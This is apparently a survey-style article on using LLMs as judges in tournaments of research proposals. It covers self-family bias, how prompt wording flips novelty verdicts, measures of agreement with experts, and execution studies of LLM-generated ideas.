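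This comparison is misleading, because the Qwen answers were better. The other three judges also gave them 54.4% of the points, but gave Yi answers only 42.1%. Compared with the other judges of the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each have a bias of 7.6 points toward their own family. Gemma's bias is 8.4 and Llama's is 3.4, for an average of 6.7. Adjusting for answer length and human annotators' opinions barely changed the estimate.

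A bias of 6.7 percentage points would turn an even contest into a lead of about 47 Elo points. The true preference may be larger, since these judges gave contradictory verdicts in 55.4% of cases when the order changed, and each contradiction counts as a tie, which can hide a preference.

Judges may prefer answers from their own family partly because they favour text that is predictable to them. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability that the judge assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in each answer. On average, tokens were about twice as probable in answers from the judge's own family as in answers from other families. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers do not claim that predictability causes the preference, because models in the same family may also share standards for a good answer.

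### What a shared generator prevents

The 2024 and 2026 tournaments avoided most of this problem by running all automated entrants on one model. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote all the proposals, and one of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, is closely related to it. If Sol favours Luna's text, both proposals in every pair benefit equally and the effect cancels out.

The cancellation is only approximate, because methods differ in how much they steer the model away from its usual wording. Text that fills in a rigid template may be less predictable to a related judge than text the model writes freely.

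Comparing the two judges gives some idea of how much kinship bias could remain. InsightAgents led AI Scientist-v2 by 216 points under GPT-5.6 Sol and by 140 under Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from another family. Clarity accounts for about 71 of the 76 points of difference. A general preference for GPT text cannot explain this, since GPT-5.6 Luna wrote both sets of proposals. Sol may find the dense text from InsightAgents' debates easier to follow than Claude does, or the two judges may have different standards of clarity. Repeating the tournament with a Claude model as the generator would help to distinguish these explanations. If Claude then preferred InsightAgents on clarity and Sol did not, kinship would be the likely cause.

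A shared generator does not protect comparisons between human and machine proposals from bias. In *Chain of Ideas*, GPT-4o also wrote up the ideas taken from published papers, so the human baseline did not have a human writing style. Without this step, the comparison is risky, although the evidence from reviews of full papers is mixed. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers rated papers written by LLMs above those written by people. In the 15 pairs with the largest score differences, human evaluators chose the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the LLM paper in 33.3%. Such extreme pairs tend to capture the LLM reviewers' worst mistakes, so the typical disagreement between LLM and human reviewers is probably smaller.

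In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three AI conferences. LLM-assisted reviews seemed especially lenient towards LLM-assisted papers. The effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for quality, because LLM-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and weak papers were more likely to be LLM-assisted.

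### Choosing an entry with the tournament's own judge

A method can also adapt to the judge before the tournament starts. Chain of Ideas (2024), for example, chose its entry from three candidates using the same comparison as Idea Arena.

Suppose that an idea's appeal to a judge is the sum of its real quality and the judge's personal taste, which vary independently between ideas, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a judge picks the idea that appeals to it most out of three, that idea's appeal will be on average about 0.85 × √2 = 1.20 above the mean. Half of this advantage comes from quality and half from a match with that judge's taste. If the same judge scores the tournament, the idea keeps the full advantage of 1.20, but with a judge of unrelated tastes it would keep only 0.60.

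For Chain of Ideas, both halves must have been small, since its ratings hardly changed with the number of candidates. Li and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of bad candidates, which are mainly what extra candidates protect against.

In 2026, two entrants used feedback from GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family as the judge GPT-5.6 Sol. ResearchAgent kept the problem, method and experiment that its Luna reviewing agents rated highest, and InsightAgents revised its drafts after criticism from a reviewer simulated by Luna. Claude Opus 4.8 is therefore the more independent judge of both systems. It rated them only slightly lower than Sol did, by 6 points for ResearchAgent and 26 for InsightAgents.

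Google's AI co-scientist, described in *Towards an AI Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025), generates scientific hypotheses with Gemini 2.0 and relies much more heavily on a tournament. Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200. The system compares hypotheses in pairs, using a simulated debate for the highest-ranked ones and a shorter comparison for the rest. Other agents refine and combine the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament too.

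The co-scientist's tournament, unlike Idea Arena, ranks individual hypotheses to decide which ones to develop. Using the same judge throughout is reasonable for that purpose. The best ratings rise as the system runs, but this alone does not show that the hypotheses are getting better, because each round selects for the judge's preferences as well as for quality.

Google therefore also used evidence from outside the tournament. On science questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were more likely to be correct, and laboratory experiments tested some of the hypotheses, including proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia. Organisers of tournaments between methods rarely have experimental results, but they can at least give every method the same number of candidates to choose from and use a final judge from a different model family than the model that chose among them.

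## How prompt wording changes novelty verdicts

There are several reasonable ways to ask a judge which of two proposals is more novel. The 2024 and 2026 tournaments each used one prompt. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of prompt matters by giving six LLM judges the same pairs of ideas under different prompts. One judge changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs.

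### Pairs with a known answer

To measure accuracy, the researchers needed pairs in which one idea was clearly more novel. They started from papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and their public reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the passages in which reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. Papers in the less novel group met the reverse conditions. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. A doctoral student who checked 50 of the extracted passages agreed with the model on 47.

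The judges saw only abstracts, without experimental results. Each novel abstract had two opponents from its own research area, an abstract from the less novel group and an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated in a single attempt, given only the name of the area. Pairs with a generated idea are closer to a tournament, where most or all of the entries are machine-generated.

The judges were three Claude models and three GPT models. Each judge compared every pair of ideas six times, three times in each order. An idea won if the judge chose it at least four times, and a three-to-three split counted as a tie. Starting from a reference configuration, the researchers changed one thing at a time, such as the prompt or the amount of reasoning.

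### Six prompts for one question

The reference prompt casts the judge as a senior conference reviewer. It defines novelty as new concepts or approaches, non-trivial combinations of existing ones, or extensions to unexplored problems. It also has three warnings: do not reward methods that string familiar parts together, do not give credit for what an idea could become, and do not assume that a new algorithm is more novel than a new dataset or analysis. The alternatives are:

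- P1 keeps the definition but drops the three warnings.
- P2 drops the definition as well.
- P3 says that reviewers for a top AI conference judged one idea novel and the other not, and asks which one they judged novel.
- P4 asks which idea is novel, without mentioning any reviewers' verdict.
- P5 says that reviewers judged one idea more novel than the other, and asks which.

P3 to P5 are variations on the prompt Si and colleagues used to have models guess which of two papers a conference had accepted. They include no definition and ask for an answer without written reasoning, so they differ from the reference prompt in several ways at once. P3 and P4 are nearly identical.

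The table shows how often each judge chose the human idea over the generated one, counting ties as errors. The percentages are calculated from the half-credit accuracies and tie rates that Sternlicht and colleagues published.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 39.6 | 63.0 | 86.4 | 63.0 | 76.0 | 77.9 |
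| P1 | 18.2 | 48.1 | 80.5 | 53.2 | 64.3 | 68.2 |
| P2 | 23.4 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 58.4 | 75.3 | 79.9 |
| P3 | 60.4 | 92.2 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| P4 | 36.4 | 58.4 | 72.7 | 56.5 | 76.0 | 40.9 |
| P5 | 33.1 | 60.4 | 78.6 | 50.6 | 59.1 | 59.7 |

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 points between P3 and P4, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. It chose the generated idea in 6 of the 154 pairs under P3 and in 76 under P4. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by only about 6 points with the same change, so a prompt that works with one version of a model may fail with the next.

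Claude Opus 4.6 also lost accuracy, but under P4 it tied on 41 pairs and chose the generated idea only once. The prompts do not offer a tie as an option, so these ties come from conflicting answers across the six calls. In a tournament that counts a conflict as half a win for each side, the ties would narrow the human ideas' lead without reversing it.

Ties were more common when one idea was machine-written. Averaged over all configurations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied on 36.6% of those pairs and 18.6% of the human-only pairs, while the GPT judges tied on 4% to 7% of either kind. When the researchers ran the reference prompt with one call per order instead of three, as in the proposal tournaments, Claude Opus 4.5's ties on pairs with a generated idea rose from 18.2% to 33.1% and GPT-5.2's from 2.6% to 11.7%. GPT-5.4's gap between P3 and P4 also grew, to 59 points.

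Dropping the warnings (P1) made all six judges perform worse, by 6 to 21 points, but it had little effect on most of them when humans had written both ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that generated ideas more often combine familiar parts. The 2026 tournament's prompt is stricter about such combinations than the 2024 prompt, so rerunning the 2026 tournament with the older definition could change its novelty ratings.

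P3 gave every judge its best result, but it may not make them better at assessing novelty. No reviewer saw the generated ideas, so a judge could do well under P3 by recognising which abstract came from a real submission. On the human-only pairs, where this shortcut does not exist, accuracy under P3 stayed within four points of the reference. Writing style does not seem to be the main clue, because P3 still beat the reference for every judge after the researchers rewrote each idea as a short statement of purpose and mechanism. GPT-5.4's gap between P3 and P4 grew to 68 points on these rewritten ideas.

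On human-only pairs, GPT-5.4 dropped about 7 points when the prompt changed from P3 to P4, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about 21. With generated ideas, GPT-5.4 dropped 53 points and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 27. A test on published papers alone would therefore have made GPT-5.4 wrongly appear to be the steadier judge.

### Instability without trusted labels

These accuracies are valid only if the generated idea is always less novel than the human one. This is plausible because the human idea comes from a highly rated paper whose reviewers praised its originality, while the generated idea comes from an older model that had no access to the literature.

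To check the assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. These included 25 pairs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had not chosen the human idea, where the assumption was most likely to be wrong. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the generated ideas novel. This is good evidence, but it comes from one person, who may have recognised machine-written abstracts. The assumption could also still be wrong in up to about 10% of pairs like these. It is weaker for ideas from newer models, which the researchers used in some further tests.

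The finding that verdicts are unstable does not depend on the labels. If a judge chooses the first idea under P3 and the second under P4, at least one verdict is wrong, and both are wrong if the ideas are equally novel. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 86 pairs, so it gave at least 86 wrong verdicts under the two prompts together. At least one of the prompts therefore led to wrong verdicts on at least 43 pairs, or 28% of the total.

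The two accuracies also give a minimum number of changed verdicts. GPT-5.4 matched the labels on 144 pairs under P3 and on 63 under P4, so its verdict must have changed on at least 81 pairs (52.6%). This minimum would hold even if the labels were random, because both counts use the same labels.

One objection is that the judge answers a different question under each prompt. It could correctly judge that reviewers would call one idea novel and that the other is actually more original. Sternlicht and colleagues accept that the prompts are not equivalent, but consider each a reasonable choice for the same purpose. The objection doesn't help tournament organisers much, because a reader who sees a column of novelty ratings won't know which question the judge answered.

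### Literature searches and longer reasoning

In one configuration, the researchers gave the judge the abstracts of five related papers for each idea (*retrieval*), which should help it recognise what is new. On the pairs with generated ideas, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 16 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 12. It made no difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, and lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 1 point and GPT-5.4's by 5. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gained only about half as much from retrieval as from P3.

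To find out why retrieval helped so little, the researchers read ten cases in which GPT-5.4 judged a single idea correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. One idea combined two mathematical tools, and its reviewers had praised the combination as new. Given a paper on each tool, the judge dismissed the idea as a direct combination of them. In another case, a generated idea proposed a model of taste and smell. Without retrieval, the judge correctly called it a broad mix of known components. With retrieval, it noted that none of the five papers covered the whole idea and called it novel. The judge had been prompted to assess novelty relative to the papers provided, which may have encouraged this mistake.

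A more thorough search did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two judges in the 2026 tournament, assessed single ideas with unlimited web searches and a very high reasoning budget. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1 that weights novel and non-novel ideas equally). Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.89 when given five abstracts, at a tenth of the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's search excluded papers from March 2025 onwards to keep it from finding the paper it was assessing, but this also hid some relevant work.

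Longer reasoning made little difference either. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low lowered scores by at most 7 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 6 points higher with less reasoning effort on the pairs with generated ideas.

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) found a similarly small benefit from reasoning models. Its benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, with novelty scores from 1 to 5 based on the reviewers' ratings. Seven models scored 277 of these ideas using the abstracts of about 25 related papers for each. The four reasoning models had macro-F1 scores between 12.3 and 17.2 out of 100, with GPT-5 the highest, and the other three models scored between 9.5 and 14.6.

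No model identified any of the 15 ideas with the lowest score, "not novel". The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and even the two best were off by 0.93 points on average, more than the 0.86 that always answering 3 would have given. Yet the models' explanations were much like the reviewers'. GPT-5 mentioned about 90% of the points reviewers had made about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new. As in the study by Jeong and colleagues, the models gave sensible reasons for wrong verdicts. But a tournament judge does not need to decide whether an idea passes a threshold, so some of these errors would not affect it.

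### When two generators compete

Sternlicht and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to a tournament. They had the six judges compare ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ideas from GPT-5.4 with ideas from GPT-5.1, on 154 pairs each. These pairs have no correct answer, so they counted how often the verdict changed with the prompt. Averaged over the six judges, changing the prompt flipped 24% to 34% of the verdicts. The rate was 13% to 25% for the GPT judges and 26% to 57% for the Claude judges.

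The next table shows the share of pairs that the stronger generator won, from the least to the most favourable of four prompts (the reference, P3, P4 and P5).

| Judge | Claude Opus 4.5 against Sonnet 4.5 (%) | GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.3–66.9 | 53.9–68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4–66.9 | 63.0–69.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.4–59.7 | 55.8–64.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4–65.6 | 60.4–67.5 |
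| GPT-5.2 | 61.7–64.3 | 65.6–70.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7–66.2 | 63.6–64.9 |

The widest range is 29 points, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging the two Claude generators. Part of it may come from ties, which count as no win in this table. This judge called 35% of the pairs ties in the main experiment under the reference prompt, so a tournament that counts ties as half-wins might show a smaller range.

The totals are much steadier than the individual verdicts. All three GPT judges preferred the stronger generator under every prompt, and their totals changed by at most 7 points. GPT-5.4's total changed by less than 5, although it had been the least consistent judge when human ideas were involved. Verdict changes in both directions mostly cancel out when two similar generators compete, but a change of wording can shift many verdicts the same way when human ideas are compared with generated ones.

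By this reasoning, the 2024 tournament result most sensitive to prompt wording is the comparison between the automated systems and Real Paper, the human baseline. The 2026 tournament had no human baseline, so its results are probably less sensitive to wording, but a definition of novelty that rewards unusual combinations could still favour one of its systems on every topic.

### Scoring alone or side by side

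The format of the judge's prompt can matter as much as its wording. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested this on research questions, which are simpler than full proposals because they do not include a method. The researchers used LLMs to reconstruct 1,434 questions that 746 recent computer science papers set out to answer. Six models then read earlier papers that influenced each study and wrote five questions of their own.

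Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on three aspects of novelty. They first scored each question alone, and then scored the authors' question and the five generated ones together. A model won if both judges gave its best question a higher score than the authors' question. These are the results for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six:

| Aspect of novelty | Alone: wins (%) | Alone: ties (%) | Together: wins (%) | Together: ties (%) |
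|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-obviousness | 27.2 | 59.1 | 49.1 | 36.8 |
| Originality | 38.4 | 44.3 | 46.0 | 37.8 |
| Addressing a gap | 53.2 | 45.7 | 63.4 | 33.1 |

On non-obviousness, GPT-5.5's losses stayed at about 14%, so its additional wins came from ties. Sinhahajari and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to break ties in favour of generated questions. But even unbiased tie-breaking would have helped GPT-5.5, because it had five attempts against one. If a judge ranked six equally good questions at random, a generated one would come first five times out of six.

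More troubling, the LLM judges often disagreed with human experts. On 50 items, two experts chose the less obvious of two questions, the authors' and GPT-5.5's best, without knowing which was which. One expert chose the authors' question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%. On the same items, Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases and DeepSeek in 52%. The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the items, but an expert and a judge agreed on only 22% to 40%.

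The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the papers the model had read. The researchers therefore asked the judges about that instead, and the preference reversed, with Gemini favouring the authors' question on 82% of the 50 items and DeepSeek on 90%. A judge can evidently detect this weakness when the prompt names it, but otherwise doesn't count it against a question's novelty.

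Sinhahajari and colleagues also report that the judges' verdicts on narrowness correlate strongly with the experts' verdicts on non-obviousness, but the evidence for this is thin. The first expert agreed with the two judges on 72% and 76% of the items, but all three usually chose the authors' question, so we would expect agreement of about 65% and 71% by chance. The second expert agreed with the judges on 46% and 50% of the items, slightly less than expected by chance.

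Changing the prompt that generates the questions also affected the verdicts. When its instructions had fewer restrictions, Gemini wrote broader questions and gave them lower novelty scores. On 50 of these broader questions, the two experts still preferred the authors' version in 62% and 56% of cases.

### Fixing several prompts in advance

Not every change of wording has a large effect. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that differed only in phrasing, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". They also repeated each instruction unchanged, to separate the effect of wording from random variation. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The effect was about three times as large for rating a summary from 1 to 5 as for the next most affected task, which is another reason to have judges choose between ideas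 rather than score them. In a smaller test by Yagubyan, switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

To measure the effect of a prompt's wording, it is essential to know how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, then repeated the comparison without changing anything. The total score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of the outcomes, only 6.7 percentage points more than the average for repeat runs, and hardly affected the total. Instructions that asked for the verdict without reasoning, and also left out several other instructions, changed 41.6% of the outcomes and lowered the total by 4 points.

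Some of the flips between the two generators may also be random variation, especially for the GPT judges, whose rates of 13% to 25% are similar to Yorke's baseline. Making six calls per pair should reduce that variation, but a repeat run would be needed to measure by how much.

Yorke recommends choosing a small set of reasonable judge setups in advance, running each one twice, and reporting how much the total and the individual outcomes change. Organisers of a proposal tournament could use their own definition of novelty, a prompt without a definition, and the prompt from an earlier tournament. With four methods and 100 topics, three prompts run twice each would take 7,200 calls per judge instead of 1,200. A pilot on 25 topics would take 1,800.

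Fixing the prompts before seeing any results is important because otherwise the choice of prompt can favour a particular entrant. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, a developer could report that Claude Opus 4.5 won either 38% or 67% of its comparisons with Sonnet 4.5, depending on the prompt, and could defend either choice. It is also better to test the prompts separately for each judge, on pairs that include generated ideas.

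The report should then give each method's score under every prompt. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, for example, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.1 in 56% to 64% of pairs, depending on the wording. This range shows whether a lead depends on one particular wording. It is not a confidence interval, because the prompts are not a random sample of all possible prompts and adding more can only widen it. In the 2026 tournament, InsightAgents would still lead AI Scientist-v2 on novelty after losing 29 points, the largest swing between two generators, but not after losing 52.6 points.

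## Whether the verdicts match experts and experiments

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and under every prompt and still be wrong. Researchers have mostly checked verdicts against the preferences of experts who read the proposals, and less often against the results of carrying out the research.

### Four ways to count agreement

Published agreement rates are hard to compare because studies treat ties differently. There are four common measures:

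- *Agreement on the winner* is the share of pairs on which two evaluators name the same winner. Some studies leave out every pair that either evaluator called a tie.
- *Exact agreement* is the share of pairs on which both give the same answer, with a tie counting as an answer.
- *Soft accuracy* gives full credit for the same answer, half credit when one evaluator calls a tie and the other names a winner, and no credit for opposite winners.
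- *Non-contradiction* is the share of pairs on which the two do not name opposite winners.

Suppose an expert and a judge compare the same ten pairs of proposals. The table shows the credit that each outcome earns.

| Outcome | Pairs | Agreement on the winner | Exact agreement | Soft accuracy | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both call a tie | 1 | left out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
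| One tie, one winner | 4 | left out | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opposite winners | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | 10 | 80% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The same verdicts therefore score anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on the measure. The score expected by chance also varies. Against an expert who always names a winner, a judge that picks randomly among the three answers gets 50% on the first measure, 33% on exact agreement, 50% on soft accuracy and 67% on non-contradiction. A judge that always calls a tie gets 100% on non-contradiction.

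Soft accuracy is the average of the exact agreement and non-contradiction rates, so a study that reports both rates can be put on the same scale as one that reports soft accuracy.

### Fourteen judges and 105 experts

*Ideation Arena*, published in August 2026, is the largest comparison of LLM and expert judgments of research proposals. Its experts listed papers they had written or recently studied and chose their fields. The researchers then sampled related papers from the previous five years and kept the 2,191 that proposed a method and had at least ten citations and ten references.

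For each paper, every system received only the titles and abstracts of the paper's references and had to propose a new method. The researchers switched off the research agents' search tools so that all the systems worked from the same literature. An expert in the field then compared two of the proposals without knowing which systems had written them. To judge overall quality, the expert chose the idea they would rather invest time and resources in.

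This design could reward a system for remembering the published paper instead of proposing something new. To check, the researchers measured how closely each proposal resembled the original paper, relative to other proposals on the same task. Systems whose proposals were closer to the original did not rank higher, with a correlation of −0.04 for overall quality and −0.08 for novelty.

Fourteen LLM judges then evaluated the same pairs, more than 6,000 in total. The table gives the soft accuracy of four of the judges. For comparison, the last two rows give the score of a judge that always calls a tie, calculated from the experts' tie rates, and the experts' agreement with each other.

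| | Overall quality | Novelty | Feasibility | Significance | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.6 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 68.8 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.3 | 61.8 | 57.7 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 60.0 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| Random guessing | 50.6 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 51.1 |
| Always a tie | 55.3 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 59.6 | 57.4 |
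| Agreement between experts | 56.8 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 56.5 | 55.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best judge on every criterion except specificity, and GPT-4o was the worst on overall quality. If Gemini never called a tie, its accuracy of 72.6% means that it picked the experts' choice in about three quarters of the pairs where they had a preference. Gemini was left out of the later test of presentation order because its original interface was no longer available, so it is unknown how accurate it would be if the two ideas in each pair were shown in the opposite order.

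All fourteen judges did worst on feasibility. Ten of them scored below the 59.2% that a judge would get by calling every pair a tie. *Ideation Arena* attributes the weak results to plausible-looking ideas with methodological flaws that LLMs miss. This may partly explain them, but the experts also agreed with each other least on feasibility and called a tie on 18.3% of pairs, compared with 10.6% for overall quality. A judge loses half a point each time it picks a winner in a pair the experts tied, however well it assesses feasibility.

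### Agreement in the two tournaments

The 2024 and 2026 tournaments were also checked against human judgments, both on a much smaller scale. In *Chain of Ideas*, the ten researchers who had chosen the topics also compared the ideas. GPT-4o agreed with them on the winner in 70.8% of comparisons on average, more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its agreement was highest on clarity (76.3%), followed by significance and expected effectiveness (both 71.0%), feasibility (70.2%), and novelty (66.5%).

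These figures are higher than GPT-4o's 56% to 60% in *Ideation Arena*, but the two sets are not comparable. *Chain of Ideas* takes its definition of agreement from Zheng and colleagues, whose results depended heavily on how they counted ties, but it does not report how it counted its own. The two papers also compared different systems, and including one very weak system, as AI-Scientist was in 2024, gives the judge many easy comparisons.

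The check in the 2026 tournament used newer judges. Two researchers who specialised in natural language processing and knew their ten topics well ranked the proposals, using the same criteria as the judges and without knowing which system had written each one. Ma and colleagues compared all four evaluators on the 150 comparisons that include InsightAgents (ten topics, three opponents and five criteria). The soft accuracies in the last column are calculated from the other two.

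| Evaluators compared | Exact agreement (%) | Non-contradiction (%) | Soft accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 44.0 | 90.0 | 67 |
| Researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.7 | 90.0 | 77 |
| Researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.0 | 93.3 | 88 |

The judges agreed with the researchers more than the researchers agreed with each other, mainly because one researcher called ties far more often than the other researcher or the two judges did. On clarity, the two researchers gave the same answer only 20% of the time but never named opposite winners.

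The researchers' disagreement also limited how well any judge could do. When they gave different answers, a judge could match only one of them, so the highest possible exact agreement was 44% plus half of the remaining 56%, or 72%. Against that limit, 63.7% and 65.0% are good results.

These results still don't show that these judges are better than Gemini was in *Ideation Arena*, because every comparison includes InsightAgents, which most evaluators preferred. On novelty, each of the four evaluators chose the other system in at most 7% of comparisons, so always choosing InsightAgents, without reading anything, would have contradicted each of them at most 7% of the time.

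Feasibility is a more demanding test because the evaluators chose the other system in 13% to 43% of comparisons on that criterion. It also produced the most opposite verdicts, with non-contradiction falling to 83.3% between the two researchers and to 85.0% between the researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each criterion has only 30 comparisons, so these figures are rough. The overall figures are uncertain too, with a 95% interval of 55.3% to 74.3% for exact agreement between the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8.

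### When the experts disagree

In *Ideation Arena*, two experts who judged the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, counting ties as half votes. Random answers with the same share of ties would agree about 50.6% of the time. Average agreement was similar in the small biology and physics pilots, at 53.9% and 55.6%.

*Ideation Arena* describes this as meaningful consensus, based on a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That alpha is hard to reconcile with the 56.8% figure, which is only about an eighth of the way from 50.6% to 100%. Even if the 56.8% counted only identical answers, alpha could not be above about 0.4 with the tie rates in the full collection. The percentage is probably safer to rely on because it is easier to interpret.

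Low agreement means that a single expert's vote is a poor answer key. Suppose that, for any pair, each expert picks the more popular proposal with probability *q*, and ignore ties. Two experts then agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Setting this to 0.568 gives *q* = 0.684, so even a judge that always picked the proposal more experts preferred would match a randomly chosen expert only 68.4% of the time. If some pairs are easier than others, this limit is lower.

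Two LLM judges scored above this limit, Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 72.6% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 68.8%. This may be because the pairs that several experts compared were harder than the rest, or because the two calculations treat ties differently. Either way, it is wrong to compare 72.6% with a maximum of 100%. A better test would have at least three experts compare each pair, score the LLM judge against their majority, and report how often one expert matches the majority of the others on the same pairs.

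The disagreement may have arisen because the proposals were close in quality, the experts valued different things, or some of them were judging outside their specialty. The experts reported their own fields, and on average they claimed almost five of the eight broad areas of computer science.

If experts disagree at random, many votes will average out the differences, and the leaderboard stayed almost the same when only half of the experts were counted. A mistake that most experts make is more serious, because more votes only make the wrong result look more certain.

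Plagiarized ideas can be mistaken for novel ones. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to search for earlier work resembling 50 LLM-written research documents, rather than rate the documents' novelty. The experts found that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed substantially from it, and the original researchers confirmed these cases. Automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate at finding them.

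An expert who judges novelty from memory, as in *Ideation Arena*, could easily miss such a source, and so could an LLM judge without a search tool. They would then agree and both be wrong. A copy of a good but little-known paper is especially likely to win, because the copied idea is already coherent and well developed. Organisers could have experts search for the sources of a sample of winning proposals, though this takes more time per proposal than voting on novelty.

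### Correct rankings from unreliable verdicts

A tournament can rank two methods correctly even if many of its verdicts are wrong. In *Chain of Ideas*, GPT-4o also judged the experiment designs and agreed with the researchers in 73.0% of comparisons. GPT-4o and the researchers still both ranked Real Paper first, Chain of Ideas second, the simple retrieval baseline third and AI-Scientist last. They differed only on the order of ResearchAgent and GPT-Researcher, which GPT-4o had rated one point apart.

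For the ideas themselves, agreement was only about two points lower, but the rankings differed more, mainly over the retrieval baseline. The agreement rate therefore doesn't fully show whether the ranking is right, because that also depends on whether the errors favour a particular method.

Suppose method A has the better proposal on 60 of 100 topics and method B on the other 40. Two judges are each right on 70 topics, but one judge's errors favour A and B equally often, while the other's mostly favour B.

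| | Judge with balanced errors | Judge that leans towards B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when A is better (60 topics) | 42 | 36 |
| Correct when B is better (40 topics) | 28 | 34 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Topics awarded to A | 54 | 42 |

If the judge's errors are balanced, A's share of the topics shrinks from 60% to 54%, but A still comes first. In a random sample of 100 topics, B would come out ahead by chance nearly one time in five, and in a sample of 400, about one time in twenty. With the judge that leans towards B, adding topics would make it more likely that B wrongly comes first.

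A second judge helps if it makes different errors from the first. If both prefer the same irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, they will agree on the same wrong ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more than either did with the researchers, as they would if they shared errors. This is weak evidence, though, because much of the difference comes from one researcher's ties, and the two judges gave opposite verdicts about as rarely as other pairs did. The study of research questions by Sinhahajari and colleagues is a clearer example, because both LLM judges favoured the generated questions more than either expert did.

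To check whether the judge favours one method, organisers can group the pairs by which method the experts preferred and calculate the judge's agreement with the experts in each group. In the example, the balanced judge would agree 70% of the time in both groups, while the other would agree 60% of the time when the experts preferred A and 85% when they preferred B. This takes no additional votes, but each group needs enough pairs to give a reliable figure.

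### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Experts can share a bias too. The best evidence comes from the execution study by Si and colleagues, which took ideas that experts had already scored and tested how they worked in practice. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote 19 of them, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 24.

Each of the 43 participants chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without being told who or what had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could change details such as datasets and baselines but not the proposed method, and made about three changes per idea. 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from. Paying the participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus cost about $114,000.

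The table gives the average scores from 1 to 10. Before execution, effectiveness was a prediction. Afterwards, reviewers based it on the results.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

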